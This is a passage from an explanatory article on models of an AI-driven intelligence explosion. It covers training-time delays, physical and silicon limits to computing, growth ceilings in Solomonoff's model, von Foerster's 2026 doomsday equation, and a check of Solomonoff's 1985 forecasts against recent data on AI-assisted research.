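| Adjusting a finished model, for example by fine-tuning | Much less than a full training run; a day for some changes |
| Training a leading model from scratch | About three months |
| Starting to print a new chip design | Weeks |
| Fitting new technology into existing chip factories | Months |
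| Printing as many AI chips as already exist | About a year |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |
| Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips | Decades |

The estimate that it takes a year to print chips is rough, and is based on how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a larger share of the new chips.

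The shortest loop can't set the pace by itself. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold to make some gains and then stall, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same. The longest loop need not set the pace either, because companies could automate the quick steps first and use the resulting progress to shorten the slow ones, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect. They also think the very slowest steps, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of progress.

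They consider it conceivable that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. Some adjustments to finished models already take only a day to make and test, and a population of fruit flies can double its number of brains in about a day. But gains from adjusting a finished model eventually run out, which leaves training time as the limit, and a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary software. If doubling every day were possible, software could improve ten-billion-fold in about five weeks, so a minimum doubling time this short would offer little protection.

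Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, doubling in length about every four years. Companies choose these lengths and could train for less time if they accepted a weaker model. Still, training time, the loop's best-known delay, has not yet started to shrink in the way a singularity requires.

A generation also takes longer than its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe that run as the last step in a long process, after companies have run experiments at various scales, generated synthetic data and trained models they never release. In early 2025, leading companies took about three months to train a model but released new ones only every year or two.

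### Does retraining block a software explosion?

If each new generation of AI needs months of training, the software loop might not be able to accelerate. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

By one estimate, software efficiency must double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Retraining adds a second step, which must also take half as long for the whole loop to go twice as fast. A company can halve the retraining time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If research would otherwise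 double its pace after a single doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger relative delay.

The calculation assumes that a training run using half as much computing takes half as long. Trammell's point about training steps that must wait for earlier ones applies here too, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't divide the work well enough. On the other hand, the calculation treats research and training as separate stages, whereas companies can keep improving their software during a training run.

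A second calculation in the note gives much longer delays. It begins on the day a company finishes training the first AI that can do all of the company's research, when software is doubling roughly every month. It compares a version in which every improvement takes effect instantly with one in which the company splits its computing power equally between research and continual retraining.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
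|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the wait in the first case and doubles it in the second. The 20% figure is based on gradual automation, with companies already shortening their training runs as research sped up, while the table is based on sudden full automation, with training runs still as long as before. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter by then or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

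Every wait in the table ends in an infinity because the calculation has no minimum training time. Adding a minimum would remove the infinity, according to Ord's theorem, but the minimum might not matter until very late. In the six-doubling version, cutting a 100-day run to about six days takes four halvings, or 24 doublings of software efficiency. By the time a one-week minimum stopped the acceleration, software would be about 17 million times as efficient as at the start.

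### Growth after the generation time stops falling

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor before AI capability reaches its ceiling. He describes the resulting growth in four phases, numbered from zero:

- In phase 0, human researchers produce exponential growth.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so growth is super-exponential.
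- In phase 2, the generation time has stopped falling. If each round still improves AI by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

With the three-month floor, phase 1 would last about three and a half years and phase 2 would bring 16-fold growth each year. On this view, a hyperbolic model could describe phase 1 well and then fail in phase 2, even if there were still plenty of room for improvement.

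Ord doesn't consider such an outcome safe. If automation made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. Safety researchers and public institutions would have a tenth of the usual time to respond. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably".

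In Burtsev's simulations, change can be sudden even with a fixed delay of half a year and a ceiling on capability. The simulated transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. Feedback too weak to amplify itself still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. He chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of both milestones for illustration, so these intervals are not forecasts.

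Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. A sustained fall in these times would be a sign of phase 1, and the level at which they stopped falling would help determine how fast phase 2 could go.

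## Physical limits: how much room for improvement the loop has

Shorter rounds and bigger budgets stop helping once a technology can't be improved any further. Every operation on a chip uses energy, every chip contains matter, and both cost money, so there must be a maximum amount of computing that a dollar, a joule or a kilogram can yield. Yet Solomonoff's x grows without limit as it approaches the infinity point.

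Jafari and colleagues turn this objection into a condition that rules out a singularity. If a facility draws at most P watts and each operation uses at least e joules, it performs at most P/e operations per second. If each operation can also improve capability by only a limited amount, capability stays finite at every date. They derive similar conditions from limits on memory and data transfer speed.

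Solomonoff accepted that his equations would fail near the point where they give infinite values. How much this matters depends on how much room for improvement remains. Estimates of that room range from about tenfold to 10^32-fold, partly because they concern different limits.

### What the laws of physics allow

In 1961 Rolf Landauer found that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever its value was before. The computer no longer holds the old value, but the laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same end state, so the difference must survive somewhere. It passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. This releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, that is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, so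 one joule is enough for at most 3.48 × 10^20 erasures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) compares this figure with the efficiency of current chips.

The number of useful operations possible per joule depends on how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The limit on erasures therefore allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the 10^13 that Forethought takes as today's figure.

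*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the gap much higher, with current AI hardware 10^19 to 10^20 times above the thermodynamic minimum, because it counts the energy used to produce one token of text. A language model performs around 10^12 operations per token, so this figure includes any energy that better software might save.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recounts that John von Neumann had suspected that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. Landauer showed that a reversible operation like NOT need not release any heat, while AND must, because its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps alone. A reversible computer could therefore dissipate less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, though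 it would still have to dissipate energy to erase its errors.

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can move to a distinguishable state at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy, and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The machine would look like a small thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second for ordinary matter that stores one bit per atom.

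The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius ℓ containing energy E can hold at most

2πℓE / (ħ v ln 2) bits,

where v is the speed of light. Sandberg puts this at around 10^43 bits for one kilogram within one metre. Lloyd estimates that his one-litre computer could hold only about 10^31 bits, and that matter reaches the bound itself only as a black hole.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. Each bit in Lloyd's computer can flip ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so distant parts have to work mostly independently. This limit already affects ordinary chips, since light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

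Expansion into space would add matter and energy, but it could not go faster than light. Sandberg notes that the volume within reach after a time t is at most 4πv³t³/3, where v is the speed of expansion. After a thousand years of expansion at the speed of light, this volume would take another 260 years to double, and each later doubling would take longer. Any growth that depends on new matter must therefore eventually fall behind exponential growth at any constant rate.

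These limits are so remote that they barely affect Solomonoff's timetable. Suppose a dollar always buys the same weight of computer, and a kilogram of computer initially performs 10^15 operations a second. Reaching Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter would take a 10^25-fold improvement. Solomonoff's curve reaches that level about a tenth of a millisecond before the infinity point.

### Silicon and electricity

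Current chip technology will reach its limits much earlier. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, can become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Each switch has to use perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum for the transistor to hold its state reliably. They assumed that a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches, and drew this number and the other inputs at random from wide ranges.

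Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100 after adjusting for precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Most of that improvement still seems to lie ahead. By Sharma's figures, the peak efficiency of Nvidia's 2024 and 2026 accelerators is still more than 100 times below the limit. The 2026 model has no better peak efficiency than its predecessor because it draws about twice the power, and its advantage comes from moving data with less waste.

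Data movement is a large part of the problem. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) for a 16-bit operation and 1,000 to 10,000 for sending a single bit off the chip. The capacitance of wire per unit length, which determines much of the energy needed to move data, hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that memory bandwidth and connections between chips could limit useful computing even if raw processing power keeps growing.

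Solomonoff's x measures computing per dollar, so the limit on energy must be converted into a limit on price. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at $3,000. If chips became free, computing would be 11 times cheaper. If they also used 207 times less energy, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper, and better manufacturing could not lower the cost further unless power became cheaper.

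*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, allows a 100,000-fold improvement in computing per dollar. It uses the same research on silicon but assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour instead of ten. It also compares 16-bit operations today with 4-bit operations at the limit. With 16-bit operations throughout and electricity at ten cents, its method gives about a 1,000-fold improvement.

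Both figures assume that nothing replaces CMOS, which the history of computing gives some reason to doubt. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the energy needed for one useful operation has fallen by a factor of more than a trillion since the 1940s, when computers used vacuum tubes. According to the article, further progress is likely to need new devices and materials, and it discusses chips that imitate features of the nervous system. Brains show that greater efficiency is physically possible. Sharma estimates that a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is tens to thousands of times as energy-efficient as AI hardware is in practice.

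Power supply limits the number of machines that can run rather than their efficiency. Sharma takes 10^12 operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, and 10^16 operations a second for a human brain, though the brain figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A machine with the computing power of one brain would then draw 10 kilowatts. Solomonoff's hundredfold community, Milestone G, consists of about a million such machines, so it would need 10 gigawatts. Data centres used an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024 and may use more than twice that by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures that Sharma cites. Milestone G would therefore have enough electricity even if chips never improved.

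But it may not be available where and when it is needed. Burtsev points out that AI also needs cooling, networks and buildings, which take years to construct and could run short long before the laws of physics become the limit. He defines physical headroom as the computing capacity that exists when software first reaches human level, divided by the capacity that human-level AI needs. In his simulations with a headroom of 2, capacity runs out between human-level AI and superintelligence, and the shortage lengthens the transition. He chose the numbers for illustration.

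### Counting the factors of ten

In a note it describes as rough research, Forethought measures the different kinds of room for improvement in one unit, effective computing power. Better software, better chips and more chips all increase it.

| Source of improvement | Factors of ten left | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Training could become far more efficient than human learning |
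| Chips, present kind | about 2 | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | Ten bits lost per operation |
| More chips, on Earth | about 5 | AI takes 10–30% of electricity, and solar power expands energy supply 3,000-fold |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 14 | Collectors in space |

Software, chips up to Landauer's limit and production on Earth add up to 23 factors of ten, or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

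The software figure is the largest of those for Earth and the least certain. Forethought compares a human lifetime of learning, at about 10^24 operations, with the training of GPT-6, which did not exist at the time and was projected to take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, human learning is 100,000 times as efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten factors of ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and because evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12. A fixed stock of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, so software improvement must have a limit, but this argument can't be used to estimate it.

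The production figure depends on how much sunlight one counts. Sharma uses a conventional figure of 10^16 watts for the energy available to a planet, which is 500 times what humanity uses now, rather than 3,000 times. That would lower the production figure by a factor of six, or just under one order of magnitude.

Genewein and colleagues list the physical limits set by Landauer's principle, the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light, but don't estimate how far current computers are from them. They say it is hard to tell from such limits whether an AI could do something specific, such as simulate a whole human brain. They estimate that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year, because each year hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper, spending grows 2.5-fold and software gets three times better. If that pace held, growth by 23 factors of ten would take 23 years.

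A hyperbolic model uses up the room for improvement much faster. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues chose for the software loop, the equations reach infinity after 19 months, and software becomes 10^12 times as efficient about 17 minutes before that. A ceiling this high would hardly change the date at which their model predicts very fast progress. Delays such as training time would slow the loop long before software reached that ceiling.

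### A ceiling in Solomonoff's model

It is easy to add a ceiling to Solomonoff's equations. Let x grow as before until it has risen M-fold, and then stop. From that moment a constant budget buys the same number of machines every year, and the community grows in a straight line:

dc/dt = R M.

At the moment x stops, the relation between c and x gives a community of √(1 + 2R(M − 1)/k).

Real technologies usually slow down before they stop. The standard model of this is the logistic equation,

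dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M),

where X is the growing quantity and α its initial growth rate. While X is far below the ceiling M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of M, and then slows as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The result is an S-shaped curve. The same bracket turns Solomonoff's progress equation into

d(ln x)/dt = k c (1 − x/M),

so that x accelerates at first and then levels off at M.

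The table, calculated for this reference, uses R = 0.1. Its last column adds wear at a rate δ of 20% a year, so the community settles at 1 + RM/δ.

| Ceiling on x, M | Community when x stops | Years until c = 100, sudden stop | Years until c = 100, gradual stop | Final community with wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 104 | 106 | 6 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 501 |
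| 10,000 | 107 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 5,001 |
| None | – | 10.9 | – | no limit |

Any ceiling on improvement keeps growth in the model from becoming infinite, but only a low ceiling changes the practical conclusion. A thousandfold ceiling delays the hundredfold community by about five months, while a tenfold ceiling delays it by more than ninety years. Whether the ceiling is sudden or gradual makes very little difference.

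Wear makes a low ceiling more restrictive. With a hundredfold ceiling and no wear, the community reaches a hundred times its original size in under 19 years. If a fifth of the machines fail each year, it never exceeds 51 times its original size, because replacing them eventually uses up the whole budget.

More money can make up for a low ceiling. With R = 1 and no wear, if x stops abruptly at a hundredfold ceiling, the community takes 4.8 years to grow a hundredfold, only slightly longer than the 4.4 years it takes without the ceiling.

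Solomonoff's example also leaves out the cost of electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 gigawatts costs about $8.7 billion a year, and his budget is $10 million. If chips became 207 times as efficient, the bill would fall to $42 million, still four times the budget. Spending the whole $10 million on electricity would then power a community about 25 times the size of the human one, or 3 to 240 times given the uncertainty about the brain. A limit on energy efficiency therefore limits how far the price of computing can fall and, unless the budget grows, how large the community can get. In this example, the small budget is the main constraint, since many companies could pay $42 million a year.

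Hyperbolic growth can also end in ways other than an S-curve. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and nonrenewable resources. Population first grows hyperbolically. If resources run short first, it levels off and probably then declines. If it becomes large while resources remain, it grows as a double exponential. The model has no finite-time singularity, but it can switch between kinds of growth very quickly.

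### How high is the plateau?

Some critics think the ceiling is close. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that all natural growth follows S-curves and that apparent exponentials are only their early parts. A logistic curve is noticeably below its exponential, by about 15%, when it reaches 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that is just starting to bend has about a sevenfold increase left. Modis also uses the history of American oil production to estimate when growth begins to affect society seriously. He puts that point at 7% of the ceiling, which leaves a 14-fold increase, and concludes that no trend behind the supposed singularity has more than about that much left.

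A ceiling that low would cause a long delay. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the hundredfold community takes 77 years to arrive if improvement stops suddenly after a 14-fold gain, and 146 years if it stops after a sevenfold gain.

But the figure of seven follows from assuming that the bend has already begun. A curve at a thousandth of its ceiling differs from an exponential by a tenth of a percent, too little to detect in technology data. So a trend that still looks exponential could have a ceiling a hundred or a million times higher. To rule this out, Modis needs his other premise, that nothing below a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society. He supports it with the example of a tree seedling, which a rabbit can eat, and with a few historical curves. Computers are a counterexample, since they had transformed many industries long before 2012.

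His forecast for chips has not held up well either. He fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors on Intel's processors, and it levelled off by the late 2020s at no more than about eight times the number at the time he was writing. His chart ends at 10 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, although it is a different kind of chip from the Intel processors.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisits his earlier list of milestones in cosmic and human history with twenty more years of data. If milestones had kept arriving on an exponential schedule, three more should have appeared, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. On his S-curve, the next one would come around 2033, and he suggests that it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields. The absence of these milestones is some evidence against a simple exponential, but it depends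 heavily on what he counts as a milestone.

Modis reports that Kurzweil agrees exponentials eventually become S-curves but thinks this will happen too late to matter. Kurzweil adds that when one technology runs out of improvements, another takes over, so a series of small S-curves can sustain a long exponential. Modis replies that the series as a whole also follows an S-curve, with its own ceiling. Both points can be true. Genewein and colleagues, who also expect an S-shaped curve, say that nobody knows at what point AI research will start to slow.

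The dispute is therefore about how high the plateau is, and some estimates exist for hardware. If computing per dollar could rise only 207-fold, as estimated for the energy efficiency of silicon, the hundredfold community would arrive after 14.3 years. With the 2,300-fold room that cheaper chips would add, it would arrive after 11.0 years, about five weeks later than with no ceiling.

These waits assume that all the room for improvement remains when artificial researchers match human ones. If computing becomes ten times cheaper before then, the room shrinks from 2,300-fold to 230-fold, and the wait after they match is 13.9 years.

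## The forecasts and their inputs against the record

The best-known dated singularity fell due on 13 November 2026. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* by Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Their formula for the population N in year t is

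N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. The typical error over the two thousand years was 7%. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

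The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his students also calculated that, with the data of their own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Relative to the time left, these errors fell only from about a quarter to about a seventh.

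In March 2026 the world had 8.3 billion people, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. The formula gives roughly 270 billion for that month. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s and then decline.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the population kept up with the forecast until about 1993, halfway to the predicted date. But Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between more people and faster growth had already broken down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell consistently as the population rose. The formula instead required growth to speed up from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993.

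This change didn't show in the total population for about thirty years because the population was already larger than the formula's figure. In 1975, for example, there were about 4 billion people, while the formula gives 3.6 billion. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have concluded that the hyperbola still held.

### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and can work together against nature. Their model therefore lets the growth rate per person rise with the size of the population. This makes dN/dt roughly proportional to N², which is Kadanoff's rule for the pollutant.

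The economist Michael Kremer gave the rule an economic explanation in 1993. In Sandberg's account of his model, output is proportional to (A L)^(1−α), where L is the number of people, A is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of people less than doubles the output. Kremer assumed that people live at subsistence level, so output per person never changes and any extra output feeds extra people. The population that a given technology can support is then proportional to A^((1−α)/α). With α = ½, for example, twice the technology supports twice the people.

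The second step is that more people have more ideas, and that new ideas build on old ones:

dA/dt = B L A,

where B is a constant. The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore BL, and population grows (1−α)/α times as fast, which gives

dL/dt = B ((1−α)/α) L².

Both quantities reach infinity at the same finite date. Ord notes that Kremer compared this with about a million years of history and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size.

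The assumption about subsistence failed because parents had fewer children, instead of more, as incomes rose. Sandberg reports that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested people had switched from having many children to investing more in each one, so that technology came to depend more on people's abilities and less on their number.

Kremer's equations have no finite-time singularity without this link. If L stays constant, dA/dt = BLA produces only exponential growth, even though each inventor is as productive as before.

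The population would have fallen below the curve soon afterwards anyway. If every woman had eight children, all of them survived, and the average mother was 28, the population would quadruple every 28 years, or grow by about 5% a year. From 2007 onwards the formula required faster growth than that.

Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster didn't expect the date to come true either. In his article, von Foerster proposed a mechanism for controlling population, a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that stopping growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen without any single controller and is now, according to Mapping Ignorance, slightly less than half that level.

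### Researchers who can be copied

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of a singularity, and suggests that AI could revive the singularity by turning money into researchers. In Kremer's loop, turning output into people depended on parents' choices and took about twenty years per child. In Solomonoff's loop, money buys a machine and the owner copies a trained system onto it. That step has no equivalent of a falling birth rate, so the 1960s slowdown is not evidence that an AI loop would fail in the same way.

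The population forecasts mainly show a limit of curve fitting. A formula matched a hundred generations of data, but the fit did not show that one of the relationships behind it was about to stop holding. The AI loop also includes relationships that depend on people's decisions, above all their willingness to keep paying for computers. Solomonoff's constant budget is an assumption about behaviour, just as Kremer's constant income per person was.

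Ordinary machines might also have made up for the missing people. Sandberg describes an extension in which technological progress is proportional to K^m × A^n, where K is the stock of machines and other capital used in research. A fixed population can then reach a singularity if m + n is greater than 1, because capital ends up growing in step with technology. In Jones's equation n is 1 − β, so m would have to exceed β. With the β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, doubling the equipment alone would have to make research more than ten times as fast, which no laboratory equipment does. In computing β is far lower, so copied researchers would have a much lower threshold to meet.

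### The inputs of 1985

Solomonoff's infinity point, around 2036, is still ahead, but four decades of data now exist on the numbers he put in.

| Input | Solomonoff's figure | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 4 years | About 2 years in Hanson's 1998 account; about 1.7 years at the recent pace |
| Fall in price, 1985 to 2025 | 1,000-fold | About a million-fold, if it halved every two years |
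| Hardware equal to one brain, 2025 | $10,000 | About $300,000, but anywhere from $30,000 to $3 million |
| People driving computer science | At most several thousand | Thousands at the leading AI companies alone |
| Yearly spending on artificial researchers | $10 million | $1 billion on research computing at OpenAI alone in 2024 |

The recent pace comes from the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper each year. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, give or take a factor of ten. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 and costs about $30,000, so a brain-equivalent machine needs about ten chips, at a total price of about $300,000.

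The price of computing fell about a thousand times further than Solomonoff expected, yet a brain-equivalent machine costs thirty times more than he forecast, or about ten times more after inflation, because his estimate of its 1985 cost was far too low. He guessed $10 million. If computing has become a million times cheaper and the machine costs $300,000 today, it would have cost about $300 billion in 1985. In his afterthoughts he allowed for an error of 3 to 10 times in his estimate, but the actual error was probably more than 10,000 times.

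The two mistakes nearly cancel. Solomonoff also wrote that the hardware might cost as little as several hundred thousand dollars by 2005. It reached that price roughly twenty years late, a small delay given the size of the errors in the forecast's inputs. If the price halves every two years, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by less than seven years.

His equations can be recalculated with the corrected figures. Ten thousand machines at $300,000 each cost $3 billion, so a budget of $10 million a year gives an R of 0.0033. If a community of size 1 halves the price every two years, the infinity point comes 15.5 years after the start, compared with 11 in his example. With OpenAI's $1 billion a year, R is 0.33 and the infinity point comes after 4.6 years.

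These waits are probably too short, because the faster price trend came from a growing research effort. A research community of constant size might not have kept halving prices every two years.

The brain may also be the wrong unit. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens. At around 10^12 operations per token, that is 5 × 10^17 operations, whereas a brain performs about 3 × 10^20 in an eight-hour day. By these estimates, a language model does a researcher's work with about a six-hundredth of the computing a brain uses. Solomonoff also suggested, as an afterthought and for a different reason, that a smaller machine might be enough.

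### The milestones

Solomonoff gave the intervals between his milestones, not calendar dates. The dates below are calculated from the range he considered more likely for Milestone B, 2 to 25 years after 1985, counting "a few years" as three.

| Milestone | Likely dates | Record at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 | No generally accepted theory |
| C: machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 1992–2020 | Reached in part |
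| D: machine that can read almost any English text and use it | 1992–2020 | Reached by language models |
| E: roughly human problem solving in certain fields | 1995–2023 | Reached in mathematics |
| F: capacity of the computer science community | 2005–2033 | Not reached, since people still steer the research |
| G: many times that capacity | 2016–2044 | Not reached |

If Milestone B had needed the full fifty years that he thought possible, Milestone G would have moved to about 2069. The actual date is likely to fall within a range this wide, so the order of the milestones is a stricter test. He was wrong about the place in that order of the milestone he considered most important. Engineers built machines that read English and solve research problems in mathematics, such as whether the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, without first agreeing on a general theory. Hall had expected this from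 the history of the steam engine.

Solomonoff thought something "superficially like" Milestone E was possible without a theory. His example was Japan's fifth-generation project, a plan to put a large number of expert systems on one very fast computer. He doubted it would get far, because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning and much human thinking is unconscious.

He was more accurate about methods. He thought it would be too much work for people to program every shade of meaning of English words into a machine, and that the machine should learn how the wider context of a phrase determines its meaning, as language models do. He also expected large parallel computers to be the cheapest way to match the brain's capacity, and the chips that train today's models work in parallel.

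Milestone C is a matter of degree. Ord lists cases in which AI has helped improve AI, starting with better optimisation algorithms for training networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026 AI was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them step by step. Ord calls these minor examples of partly automating the process.

The last two intervals may be the least accurate. Solomonoff allowed about ten years to build enough machines to get from E to F, and eleven more to reach G. But Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already generate the tokens for at least 200 times as many researchers as his ten thousand. Such a company would therefore reach F and G at once, as soon as it had AI that could fully replace a researcher.

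### Is the loop already running?

In a study OpenAI published in September 2026, Li and colleagues report that by mid-August the coding agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also found that its staff were running more experiments and delegating more complex tasks.

If an agent's workday achieved as much as a person's, the research community c would have grown from 1 to 4.1, and progress would be 4.1 times as fast under Solomonoff's equation. But the figure measures only how long agents ran, and Li and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of effective research labour or of r. OpenAI noted that more computing power had contributed and that human steering and bottlenecks still mattered.

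METR's central estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If OpenAI's pace had also doubled, two explanations would fit the figures equally well. Agents could be as good as people while extra researchers duplicate each other's work, with a λ of about 0.5, since 4.1^0.5 is about 2. Alternatively, λ could be 1 and an agent's workday worth a third of a person's. Even much better agents would bring only modest gains under the first explanation, but could bring large ones under the second.

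Rising investment also makes it harder to infer feedback from faster progress. OpenAI's budget and staff have grown rapidly, and more money and people can speed up research without any help from AI. If a company's pace of progress doubled over one year, the cause could be entirely a budget that investors double every year, or entirely hyperbolic feedback on a constant budget.

| Years | Pace with rising investment and no feedback | Pace with feedback and constant investment |
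|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | no finite value |

The two records differ by at most about 6% in the first year, which is much less than the uncertainty in any measurement of AI progress, and they separate only in the second year. The first company resembles Kurzweil's model, in which resources grow on their own schedule, and its pace would stop rising as soon as investors stopped increasing the budget.

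Davidson noted that progress at Anthropic sped up even though the computing power used for training did not grow any faster than before. That rules out one alternative explanation, but not others, such as more staff or more computing power for experiments.

Showing that AI caused the acceleration would not be enough either. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles the pace of research once, but growth keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. A loop with an r of 0.5 also begins with a visible speed-up when AI starts to help, which then fades, so the size of the first jump is weak evidence of whether r is above 1.

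Measures of what AI can do don't settle the matter either. Ord's doubts about METR's time horizon apply here. The version of the test he discusses also had no tasks longer than 16 hours of human work, so METR needed new tasks to measure longer horizons. If growth appears to change when the tasks do, it's hard to tell whether growth really changed or the new tasks only made it look that way.

### A blow-up date with error bars

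The models so far produce a single date, even though discoveries come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth of software efficiency, S, with separate improvements that arrive at random, each multiplying S by the same factor. Their average arrival rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next arrive sooner on average.

With randomness, the model is still certain to blow up if r is above 1 and never does otherwise. But the date now has a probability distribution, whose width depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses Chan and colleagues' exponents and assumes that software initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

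| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Range that contains 90% of outcomes | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
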